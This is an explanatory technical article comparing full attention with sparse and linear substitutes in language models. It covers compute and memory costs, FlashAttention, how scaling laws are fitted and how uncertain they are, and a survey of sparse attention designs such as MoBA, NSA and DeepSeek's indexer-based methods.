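# Do sparse and linear attention keep pace with full attention as language models grow?

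## What full attention computes and what it costs

A language model uses attention to relate each word of a text to the words before it. In full attention, the original form, every word can draw on every earlier word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A document ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation for attention. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that need less computation, most of them in two families. Sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier words, and linear attention replaces them with a summary of fixed size. These substitutes are useful only if models that use them improve as fast with size as full-attention models do, and researchers have disagreed about whether they do.

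In 2022, the evidence suggested that sparse and linear attention did not keep pace with full attention as models grew. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) enlarged Performer, a linear-attention model, from 224 million to 739 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). Its prediction error fell by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard design. Newer results are more favorable. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that xLSTM, a relative of linear attention, predicted text better than full-attention models for the same training compute at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported that sparse attention performed on a par with full attention in a model with 109 billion parameters.

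### How a layer computes attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. Nearly all large models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

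The attention part multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $t$, the layer takes the dot product of its query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of each token $i$ up to and including $t$. The result is a score for how well the two match. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ that add up to one, and the output $o_t$ is the average of the values $v_i$ under those weights:

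$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a token that scores 5 points above another gets about 148 times as much weight. Full attention can therefore pick one token out of thousands and copy its value almost unmixed. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too concentrated. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division they would push the softmax into regions where its gradients are almost zero, leaving little signal for training.

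The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask. In training, the model processes a whole text at once and predicts the next token at every position. It could copy that token if later tokens were visible, so the software sets their scores to minus infinity, and the softmax then gives them a weight of zero.

The weights depend on how well a particular query matches every key, and future queries aren't known in advance. The layer therefore can't replace the earlier tokens with a summary and still get the same output, so it has to keep every key and value and read them all again for each new token.

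A layer runs several of these computations in parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. The heads divide the width between them, so each of $h$ heads works with vectors of length $d/h$, and together they take about as much computation as one head of full width. Two later variants store less per token. In grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed in *GQA*, several query heads share a single key head and value head. In multi-head latent attention, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model stores a short compressed vector for each token, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads, and a small extra key that encodes the token's position. Both are still full attention, because the model compares each query with the keys of all earlier tokens.

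### Counting the operations

In each layer, attention uses four $d \times d$ matrices, one each for queries, keys and values and one that mixes the outputs of the heads. Together they hold $4d^2$ numbers. The feed-forward network, which expands each token's vector to four times its width and shrinks it back, holds another $8d^2$. Each of these $12d^2$ numbers is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so this part of the layer takes $24d^2$ operations per token, however long the text is.

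The attention scores and sums do depend on length. With $n$ tokens visible, each dot product takes $2d$ operations, counted over all heads, and adding each weighted value to the total takes another $2d$. That makes $4nd$. The appendix of *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) goes through the same count term by term and arrives at the same ratio between the two parts:

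$$\frac{4nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{6d}$$

Each token takes $4nd$ operations, so a text of $n$ tokens takes $4n^2d$, which grows with the square of the text's length. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, but this holds for both parts, so their ratio doesn't change. The exponentials add little computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) counts three operations per head for each pair of tokens. For GPT-3 that makes 288 operations per pair, compared with 49,152 for the scores and sums.

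GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, is a useful worked example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it has 96 layers, a width of 12,288, 96 heads of length 128, and a context (the longest text the model can take in) of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 used sparse attention in alternate layers, but the figures here assume full attention in all 96. The part of the computation that does not depend on text length takes about 348 billion operations per token.

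| Tokens visible | Attention scores and sums, last token | Ratio to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 9.7 billion | 0.03 |
| 73,728 | 348 billion | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 trillion | 14 |

At GPT-3's context length, attention adds about 3% to the compute needed for the last token. Attention takes as much compute as the rest of the layer at $n = 6d$, or about 74,000 tokens, and about 14 times as much at a million tokens.

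These figures are for the last token of a text, which attends to all the tokens before it. The average token attends to about half the text. If the software skips the masked pairs, attention's compute relative to the rest therefore also halves, to 1.4% at 2,048 tokens and about 7 times at a million. Published formulas differ by a factor of two for this reason. The Megatron-LM count assumes that every token attends to the full length. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-writing model, explicitly halves the figure to account for the mask, and the $2nd$ per token per layer in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, agrees with the halved count.

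A substitute for attention that required no computation would have removed only about 1.4% of the operations in a training run of GPT-3's shape, and almost any loss of quality would have outweighed that saving. Kaplan and colleagues left attention's length-dependent computation out of their estimate of training compute. They counted six operations per parameter per token, because their models were far wider than a twelfth of their context, which was mostly 1,024 tokens. Later work on scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size and training, often used the same rule. Beck and colleagues objected that it erases the difference between linear and quadratic designs. The omission matters at the lengths they used. In a model of width 4,096 trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds an average of about 17% to the rule's estimate.

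At the same text length, attention takes a smaller share of the compute in a wider model, because its compute grows with the width $d$ while that of the rest of the layer grows with $d^2$. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that attention matches the rest of the layer at $8d$ tokens instead of $6d$, because it assumes a feed-forward network with three matrices where GPT-3 has two. For a width of about 8,000, that is some 64,000 tokens, and the chapter concludes that for large models the quadratic growth in compute "is not actually a huge obstacle to longer context training". That is fair for texts of tens of thousands of tokens. Lai and colleagues, however, consider workloads such as programs that work through whole code repositories over hundreds of steps and need hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.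 At a million tokens, by the textbook's formula, attention takes about 15 times as much compute as the rest of the layer.

### Reading a prompt, generating a reply, storing the cache

An operation count predicts running time poorly, because a chip also takes time to fetch the numbers it works on. How much this matters depends on what the model is doing.

During prefill, the phase in which a model reads the prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel. Each key that the chip fetches from memory serves many queries, so the arithmetic units stay busy and the time taken depends mainly on the number of operations. For attention, that number grows with the square of the prompt's length, which lengthens the wait before the first word of the reply. Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless presented attention as the faster choice for translation. An attention layer needs on the order of $n^2d$ operations,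 while the older recurrent layer needs $nd^2$, and the sentence length $n$ was usually smaller than the model's width $d$. Recurrent layers of that time also had to process tokens one after another, even in training.

When generating the reply (decoding), the model produces one token at a time and appends it to the text before starting on the next. Because of the causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. Attention for each new token then takes $4nd$ operations per layer, which is linear in the length so far, but the chip has to read the entire cache each time.

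The cache holds one key and one value per token in each layer, or $2nd$ numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, a model of GPT-3's shape needs 4.7 megabytes per token, which comes to 9.7 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens and 4.7 terabytes at a million. The cache's size in bytes equals the number of attention operations in the table above, so the chip performs only one operation for each byte it fetches. Modern chips can perform far more than that in the time it takes a byte to arrive. How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention keeps a chip's arithmetic units fully occupied when reading prompts of about 240 tokens or more, but never during generation. Grouped-query attention raises the number of operations per byte in proportion to the number of query heads that share a key, but that number is small.

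Serving many users at once makes the imbalance worse. A chip can fetch the model's weights once and use them for every request in a batch, but each request has its own cache. With 32 requests of 2,048 tokens each, generating with a model of GPT-3's shape would require reading about 348 gigabytes of weights and 309 gigabytes of cache per step. Attention would therefore account for nearly half of the memory traffic, though it makes up only 3% of the operations.

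A model's cache can outgrow memory before speed becomes a problem. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) considers a variant of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, in which every head has its own keys and values. On 64 chips handling 256 requests at a time, the cache no longer fitted in memory once the context passed 512 tokens. Shared and compressed keys address this problem. Ainslie and colleagues converted a trained model, T5-XXL, to eight key-value heads, which cut its time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds while its average score across tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. With a single key-value head, it took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. They tested only encoder-decoder models, on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, and expected a larger benefit for the decoder-only models that have since become standard.

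Savings of this kind reduce the memory needed per token, but total memory still grows linearly with the number of tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B stores about 500 kilobytes per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), roughly a ninth of what a model with GPT-3's shape would store. A prompt of 100,000 tokens still fills 50 gigabytes, and the model must reread all of it for every token of the reply. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the total amount read grows with the length of the prompt times the length of the reply, plus a term in the square of the reply length. For a reply of 10,000 tokens to that prompt, the model reads about 525 terabytes.

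A substitute for full attention can therefore reduce one of these costs more than another. At a million tokens, the sparse attention of Lai and colleagues needs 28.4 times fewer attention operations per token than grouped-query attention. On Nvidia's H800 chips, it read prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

### FlashAttention

Engineers also found ways to run full attention much faster without changing its result, so the substitutes had to compete with an improving baseline. The best known of these methods is *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). Dao, Fu and colleagues observed that standard software wasted most of its time moving data to and from memory. It computed the full $n$ by $n$ table of scores for each head, wrote it to the chip's main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the weights and read those back to average the values. At a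 million tokens, the table for one head would fill two terabytes.

A graphics chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster on-chip memory. On the Nvidia A100 that Dao and colleagues used, the main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The on-chip memory is about ten times as fast, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the on-chip memory and finishes all the work on each pair of blocks there, so it never writes the table of scores to main memory.

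The softmax denominator sums over all the tokens, but each block contains only some of them, so the software keeps running totals. For each query it stores the largest score so far, $m$, the sum of exponentials so far, $\ell = \sum_i \exp(s_i - m)$, and the matching weighted sum of values. (Subtracting $m$ keeps the exponentials from overflowing and cancels out in the end.) When a new block raises the maximum to $m'$, the software multiplies both sums by $\exp(m - m')$ and then adds the new terms. After the last block it divides the weighted sum by $\ell$. The result is the same as with the ordinary softmax, apart from rounding. The backward pass in training needs the weights again, and FlashAttention recomputes them block by block instead of storing them.

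Recomputing adds arithmetic, but FlashAttention is still faster. In a test on the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention performed 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for the standard method. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3, and it took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The extra memory it needs grows linearly with the length of the text. The number of operations still grows quadratically, and so does the memory traffic, though with a much smaller constant, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. FlashAttention also leaves the key-value cache the same size, because the cache holds the same keys and values.

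FlashAttention made full attention harder for approximate methods to beat. Many approximate methods at the time used fewer operations than standard attention but ran no faster in practice, which Dao and colleagues gave as one reason few people had adopted them. FlashAttention was faster than every method in the comparison up to 512 tokens, and some approximations began to overtake it only beyond about 1,000 tokens.

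Engineers have kept refining the method for each generation of chips, and the gains are now smaller. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on the speed of the fourth version of FlashAttention by an average of 7.3% on Nvidia's B200. Where attention takes up most of the computing time, a program that runs 7.3% faster can process a text about 3.6% longer in the same time.

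## What "keeping pace" means in a scaling comparison

To find out whether a substitute keeps pace with full attention, researchers train models of several sizes with each design and compare their loss. Loss measures the error in predicting the next token as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. A substitute keeps pace if the ratio of its training compute to full attention's, at the same loss, doesn't grow as models get larger.

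### Scaling laws and how researchers fit them

The most common formula for a scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data because text is never fully predictable. The term with $N$ shrinks as the model grows, and the term with $D$ as the training data grows. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or a loss of about 1.94.

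A fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. If training takes $C = 6ND$ operations, the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Putting the best $N$ and $D$ back into the formula leaves a simpler law in compute alone:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The part of the loss above $E$ is the reducible loss. It falls in a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and the slope, $\gamma$, is the steepness of that line. The Chinchilla constants give a slope of about 0.154. Kaplan and colleagues earlier found 0.050, but their formula has no $E$ and treats the whole loss as reducible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small transformers and noted that the Chinchilla study used a different tokenizer and different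 data. Slopes are therefore comparable only within a study that trains both designs on the same text and fits them the same way.

Researchers fit the curves in two main ways. In a parametric fit, they train models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and search for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. In a fixed-compute fit, they choose several compute budgets and, at each one, train small models on many tokens and large models on few. Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size then forms a U for each budget. They fit a parabola to each U, and its lowest point gives the best model size for that budget. A power law fitted to these sizes shows how the best size grows with compute.

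Fixed-compute fits give each design its own best size at every budget, which matters when the designs spend different amounts on attention. But they fit a parabola to a U-shaped loss curve that is not exactly parabolic. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla constants. With model sizes spread from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, the parabolas misplaced the optimum by about 4%. The error was the same at every budget, so the slope was still correct. Errors can be larger with real runs. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the parabolas put the best number of training tokens about 60% higher than a parametric fit did.

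### Offsets and slopes

Suppose full attention and a substitute have the same irreducible loss. If their curves coincide, the substitute is as good at every scale. If the substitute's curve has the same slope but is offset upward, the substitute stays behind by a constant proportion. If its curve has a shallower slope, the substitute falls further behind as models grow.

The compute multiplier expresses these gaps in a common unit, which is how many times as much training compute one design needs to match the other's loss. If a substitute's reducible loss is $r$ times as high and both slopes are $\gamma$, the multiplier is $r^{1/\gamma}$. With a slope of 0.05, a reducible loss that is 1% higher gives a multiplier of $1.01^{20}$, or about 1.22, at every scale. With Chinchilla's slope of 0.154, the same 1% gap requires about 7% more compute.

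If the slopes are 0.050 for full attention and 0.048 for the substitute, and both curves start at the same loss, the multiplier is $x^{0.050/0.048 - 1}$ after compute has grown by a factor $x$.

| Growth in compute | Multiplier with a 1% offset, both slopes 0.050 | Multiplier with slopes of 0.050 and 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 times | 1.22 | 1.33 |
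| 1,000,000 times | 1.22 | 1.78 |

A substitute with a shallower slope can look better in small models. With these slopes, one that starts with 1% lower reducible loss stays ahead until compute has grown about 150-fold.

All this assumes that the two designs have the same $E$. Gundlach and colleagues treat $E$ as a property of the text, which is reasonable, but researchers can't observe it directly. If a substitute had a higher $E$, its multiplier would grow without limit even if the slopes were equal.

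Small slope differences are very hard to measure. Over a tenfold range of compute, slopes of 0.050 and 0.048 separate the reducible losses by less than 0.5%, or about 0.006 at a total loss of 3. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with a hybrid that uses linear attention in three layers out of four. They fitted curves to 35 measurements per design, from models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The measurements lay within about 1% of the curve, or 0.03 at a loss of 3. The 95% interval for $\alpha$ ran from 0.14 to 0.34 for the transformer and from 0.15 to 0.27 for the hybrid. To get a clearer answer, they set both exponents to 0.22 for both designs and refitted the other constants. The hybrid then had a reliably lower $B$, 83.7 against 94.9, which means it needed less data. This is good evidence of an offset in the range they tested, but a fit that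 assumes equal exponents can't show that the slopes are equal.

Training more models reduces the uncertainty in a scaling fit less than one might expect. The Chinchilla study trained over 400 models and reported an interval only about 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs the best model size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis, argued that this was implausibly narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data points from the published figure and estimated a width of about 0.045.

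Large slope differences show up in small models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, an older recurrent network and the ancestor of xLSTM, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM's slope was 0.067 and the transformer's was 0.093. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. When they undid four later refinements to the transformer, its slope fell only to 0.089. They call the two transformer slopes near-identical, although by the arithmetic above the difference would still mean a multiplier of about 1.36 for every thousandfold rise in compute.

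Researchers disagree about whether changes within the transformer family can alter the slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so architectural details affect only the coefficients. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report a counterexample. They added a step between groups of layers that normalizes the vectors and adds back the output of the earliest layers. The standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute as the modified one at $10^{18}$ operations and 1.25 times as much at $10^{20}$. Making the transformer deeper gave a constant advantage of about 1.08 times.

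In the same experiments, the modified model lost its slope advantage when Chen and colleagues trained it with the learning rate and other settings that suited the standard transformer. Tuning the training recipe for one architecture can therefore make another, such as a substitute for attention, appear to scale badly.

### What to hold equal

The outcome also depends on what the comparison holds equal. Matching parameters and training tokens shows which design learns more from the same data, but it gives a substitute no credit for needing less computation. Matching the number of operations does, and matching training time also accounts for how well the software and chips handle each design. A method with fewer operations may run no faster, as the history of FlashAttention showed.

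Exact matches are often impossible. *CoWindow Attention* (2026), a study of sparse attention, matches parameters only approximately because its variants use projection matrices of different sizes. Its sparse variants perform about the same number of operations on the tokens they select, and the scaling plots count the operations of the whole model. The study also counts the connections between tokens that each model computes, since tokens near the start of a text have fewer earlier tokens to attend to. Merrill and colleagues cut the number of heads in their largest hybrid model from 32 to 30 and shortened the keys, which brought it to 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for the transformer, at a similar training speed.

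The usual estimate $C = 6ND$ isn't accurate enough for comparing attention methods, because it leaves out the computation that depends on text length. In the earlier example of a model of width 4,096, the omission was about 17%. At a slope of 0.05, that much extra compute lowers the reducible loss by about 0.8%, which can be as large as the difference a study is trying to measure. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact counts when they compared xLSTM with transformers.

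When the compute estimate includes attention, the context length can determine which design needs less compute to reach a given loss. Averaged over a text of $n$ tokens, full attention raises training compute from $6ND$ to about $6ND\,(1 + n/12d)$, where $d$ is the model's width. Suppose a substitute has negligible length-dependent compute but needs 1.22 times as much compute by the $6ND$ estimate to reach the same loss. At a width of 4,096, full attention needs less compute for sequences of up to about 10,800 tokens, and the substitute needs less for longer ones. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the break-even point is about 32,000 tokens.

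At a fixed context length, a substitute for full attention saves a smaller share of the compute as models get wider, so its advantage can shrink even if its loss keeps pace. Longer contexts favor the substitute, provided that its loss doesn't get worse relative to full attention on longer texts. It might, because a longer text contains more for the model to keep track of. Training comparisons also leave out the compute and memory needed to run the model afterwards, where the key-value cache may matter more than anything counted here.

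### Loss, benchmark scores and recall

Most scaling studies measure loss, because it changes smoothly with scale and every token contributes to it. Users care more about whether a model can solve a problem or find a fact in a document, and two models with the same loss can differ in how well they do either.

Benchmark scores often follow loss. Chen and colleagues saw no discrepancy between them, but they did not modify the attention mechanism. Merrill and colleagues found a less consistent relationship when they trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer in which most layers attend only to recent tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. At the end of the main training run, it led by 3.7 points in mathematics but trailed by 2.5 in programming. After a further stage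 of training on selected data, it had a small lead in programming. A comparison using one benchmark at one stage could therefore have favored either design.

Recall, the ability to reproduce a specific item from earlier in the text, can differ even more. In their scaling runs, Merrill and colleagues found that a model with only linear-attention layers had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute. They separately trained small models to look up one entry in a list of 128 bits. The linear-attention model was correct 68% of the time and the transformer 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on this kind of exact lookup, so weak recall adds little to the average loss.

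### Extrapolating beyond the largest run

Researchers usually fit scaling laws to small models to predict the loss of large ones, and this can work well when the gap in scale is moderate. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 times the compute of the largest run in their fit, and its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. Merrill and colleagues fitted a transformer curve to models of up to 1 billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model to within 1.7%.

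Even errors of this size matter when comparing two designs, because the predicted difference between them can be almost as small. The prediction at 32 billion parameters was off by about 0.03. At $10^{22}$ operations, the same study predicts a loss 0.04 lower for the hybrid than for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

The uncertainty is much larger over longer extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extrapolated to as much as 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one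 still differed by a factor of about 75. Two designs trained on the same data may share some of this error, which would make their ratio more reliable than either curve, but the error is not guaranteed to cancel.

Two fits to Merrill and colleagues' data each explain more than 99.7% of the variation in the measured losses, but they give different predictions for whether the hybrid or the transformer does better at large scale. When all five constants are free, the hybrid's advantage grows with size. The transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens to reach a set loss at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, although the interval for the 70-billion estimate runs from 0.7 to 5.8. When both exponents are fixed at 0.22, the transformer has the slightly lower irreducible loss, 1.55 compared with 1.58. With those constants, the two designs are about level at Chinchilla's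 size and token count, and the transformer does better at larger scales.

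## Sparse attention: attending to fewer tokens

Sparse attention keeps the softmax of full attention but applies it to only some of the earlier tokens. If a token attends to $m$ tokens instead of $n$, its scores and sums take $4md$ operations per layer instead of $4nd$. Choosing the $m$ tokens is hard because finding the best ones would require comparing the query with every key, which takes half of the $4nd$ operations. Some designs therefore choose tokens by position alone. Others group tokens with similar content, and most of the most recent designs train a small scorer, called the indexer, to choose tokens with little computation.

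### Patterns fixed by position

OpenAI researchers introduced an early example, the Sparse Transformer, in 2019. In its strided pattern, some heads attend to the latest $\ell$ tokens, and others attend to every $\ell$-th token back to the start. In a text of $n$ tokens, each query attends to at most $\ell + n/\ell$ tokens across both kinds of head. Setting $\ell = \sqrt{n}$ minimizes this sum at $2\sqrt{n}$, so total computation is proportional to $n\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n^2$. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 200 tokens per query.

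A model with at least two layers can still use information from every earlier token. Suppose the stride is 100 and the output at token 10,000 depends on information from token 1,234. Token 9,934 is exactly 87 strides after token 1,234, so it can attend to token 1,234 in one layer, and token 10,000 can attend to token 9,934 in the next. But token 9,934's vector can't depend on later tokens and has to carry other information too, so it may lose a fact whose importance becomes clear only later.

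Longformer and BigBird, both from 2020, combine a sliding window with a few global tokens. A global token attends to the whole text, and every other token can attend to it. BigBird also adds random connections between tokens. Apart from the global tokens, each token attends to a fixed number of others, so total computation grows linearly with the text's length. Both designs suit models that read a whole text at once, for example to classify it. Global tokens help less in a model that predicts the next token, because the causal mask limits each one to the text before it. *CoWindow Attention* points out that such patterns keep only predetermined paths to distant tokens. A detail outside the window is lost unless one of those paths carries it.

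The simplest pattern is a sliding window on its own. Each token attends to the $w$ most recent tokens, and the model can delete older keys and values, so the key-value cache stops growing. Stacking layers extends the reach, because the vectors in the window already contain information from tokens further back. With $L$ layers, information can travel about $w \times L$ tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this limit to show that a deleted window cache can be restored by recomputing only the last $w \times L$ tokens. The larger model has 61 layers and windows of 128 tokens, so the limit is 7,808 tokens. If the model had no other form of attention, earlier text could not affect its predictions.

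Many window designs also keep the first tokens of the text visible. A head's softmax weights have to add up to one even when no token is relevant, and in that case trained models tend to put the weight on the first token. Lai and colleagues saw this in every head they examined in two layers of their sparse model, even though no rule forced the model to select the start of the text. The DeepSeek-V4 models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which lets a head's weights add up to less than one.

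CoWindow Attention is a newer fixed pattern that covers the whole text by dividing it among the heads. All heads attend to the start of the text and the most recent tokens. The pattern splits the distances in between into equal ranges and gives one range to each key-value head. With eight key-value heads, the long-range part takes an eighth of the operations that full attention would need at any length, so the number of operations still grows quadratically with length. Each head also can't attend to most of the distant text. If only one head has learned to match names, for example, it can't find a name in another head's range.

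### Grouping tokens by content

Reformer, published in 2020 by researchers at Google and Berkeley, groups tokens by content. A query gives most of its weight to keys that point in a similar direction, so Reformer uses locality-sensitive hashing, which usually assigns similar vectors to the same bucket. It uses the same vector $x$ as a token's query and key, and multiplies it by a random matrix $R$. The bucket number is the position of the largest number in the combined list $[xR, -xR]$. Reformer then sorts the tokens by bucket and splits the sorted list into chunks of equal size. Each token attends only to members of its bucket in its own chunk and the one before. The computation grows roughly with $n \log n$.

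Hashing can miss a relevant token by chance. Suppose a matching key lands in the query's bucket 60% of the time. One round of hashing misses it 40% of the time. Four independent rounds all miss it about 2.6% of the time, but take four times as much computation.

In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised two objections to later methods that use hashing or clustering. Assigning a token to a bucket is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it to improve the choice during training. Methods that pick individual tokens also have to fetch them from scattered places in memory, which is much slower on graphics chips than reading continuous stretches. Yuan and colleagues therefore select whole blocks of neighboring tokens, which they argue loses little because neighboring keys tend to be similarly important.

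### Learned selection

Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), from 2025, adds very little to ordinary attention. It cuts the text into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and scores each block by the dot product of the query with that average. The query attends to the $k$ blocks with the highest scores, always including its own. MoBA uses the averages only to choose blocks, as *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) makes clear, and computes attention with all the original keys and values in those blocks.

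A single relevant token may barely change its block's average. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, estimated how often this causes a wrong choice. In their model, the gap between the scores of the right block and an irrelevant one, divided by the gap's standard deviation, is

$$\text{SNR} = \Delta\mu\,\sqrt{\frac{d_k}{2B}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, $B$ is the number of tokens in a block, and $\Delta\mu$ is the total amount by which the relevant tokens in the block outscore ordinary ones. Suppose a block contains four relevant tokens that each score 0.5 higher than the rest, so $\Delta\mu = 2$. With keys of length 64, an irrelevant block outranks the right one 31% of the time if blocks hold 512 tokens, and 16% of the time if they hold 128. Smaller blocks make the choice more reliable, but there are more of them to score. The original MoBA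 software ran slower than full attention with small blocks, so Xiao and colleagues wrote new software to make small blocks practical. They also mixed each key with the few before it, which encourages related tokens to cluster in the same block.

Native Sparse Attention (NSA), from Yuan and colleagues, replaces the plain average with a small trained network that compresses each block into one key and one value. The query attends to all the compressed blocks for a rough overview of the text. The layer reuses the attention weights from this step as block scores and attends to the original tokens of the highest-scoring blocks. It also attends to a sliding window of recent tokens and adds up the three outputs with learned weights between 0 and 1. Because the rough overview contributes to the output, ordinary training on next-token prediction also improves the block scores. Each of the three parts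 has its own keys and values, since local patterns are easy to learn and could otherwise keep the long-range parts from learning. The number of compressed blocks grows with the text, so computation still grows quadratically, though NSA needs much less of it than full attention. If compressing a block loses a detail, that detail can't raise the block's score, so the layer may skip the original tokens that contain it.

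DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), selects individual tokens. Its indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has its own queries $q_{t,j}$, one for each of a small number of heads, and its own key $k_s$ for each token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token. The layer then attends to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Scoring tokens one by one avoids the problem of averages, but all the attention heads share one list, so tokens useful to one head can displace tokens useful to another. Sharing also lets every head use each fetched token, which partly offsets the slowness of reading scattered memory.

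The DeepSeek-V4 models shorten the list of tokens before attending to it. In layers with Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges keys and values into one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a learned weighted average over eight neighboring tokens, so adjacent entries overlap. An indexer like DSA's then picks the best 512 entries in the smaller model, Flash, or 1,024 in the larger one, Pro. In layers with Heavily Compressed Attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. At a million tokens, the indexer in a Compressed Sparse Attention layer compares the query with 250,000 entries, while a Heavily Compressed Attention layer attends to about 7,800.

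Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens in their original form, because a query can't use the merged entry for its own block, which would include later tokens. The two kinds alternate through most of the model. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), Flash has 21 layers with an indexer, 20 that read the heavily compressed cache, and two at the start that use only sliding windows.

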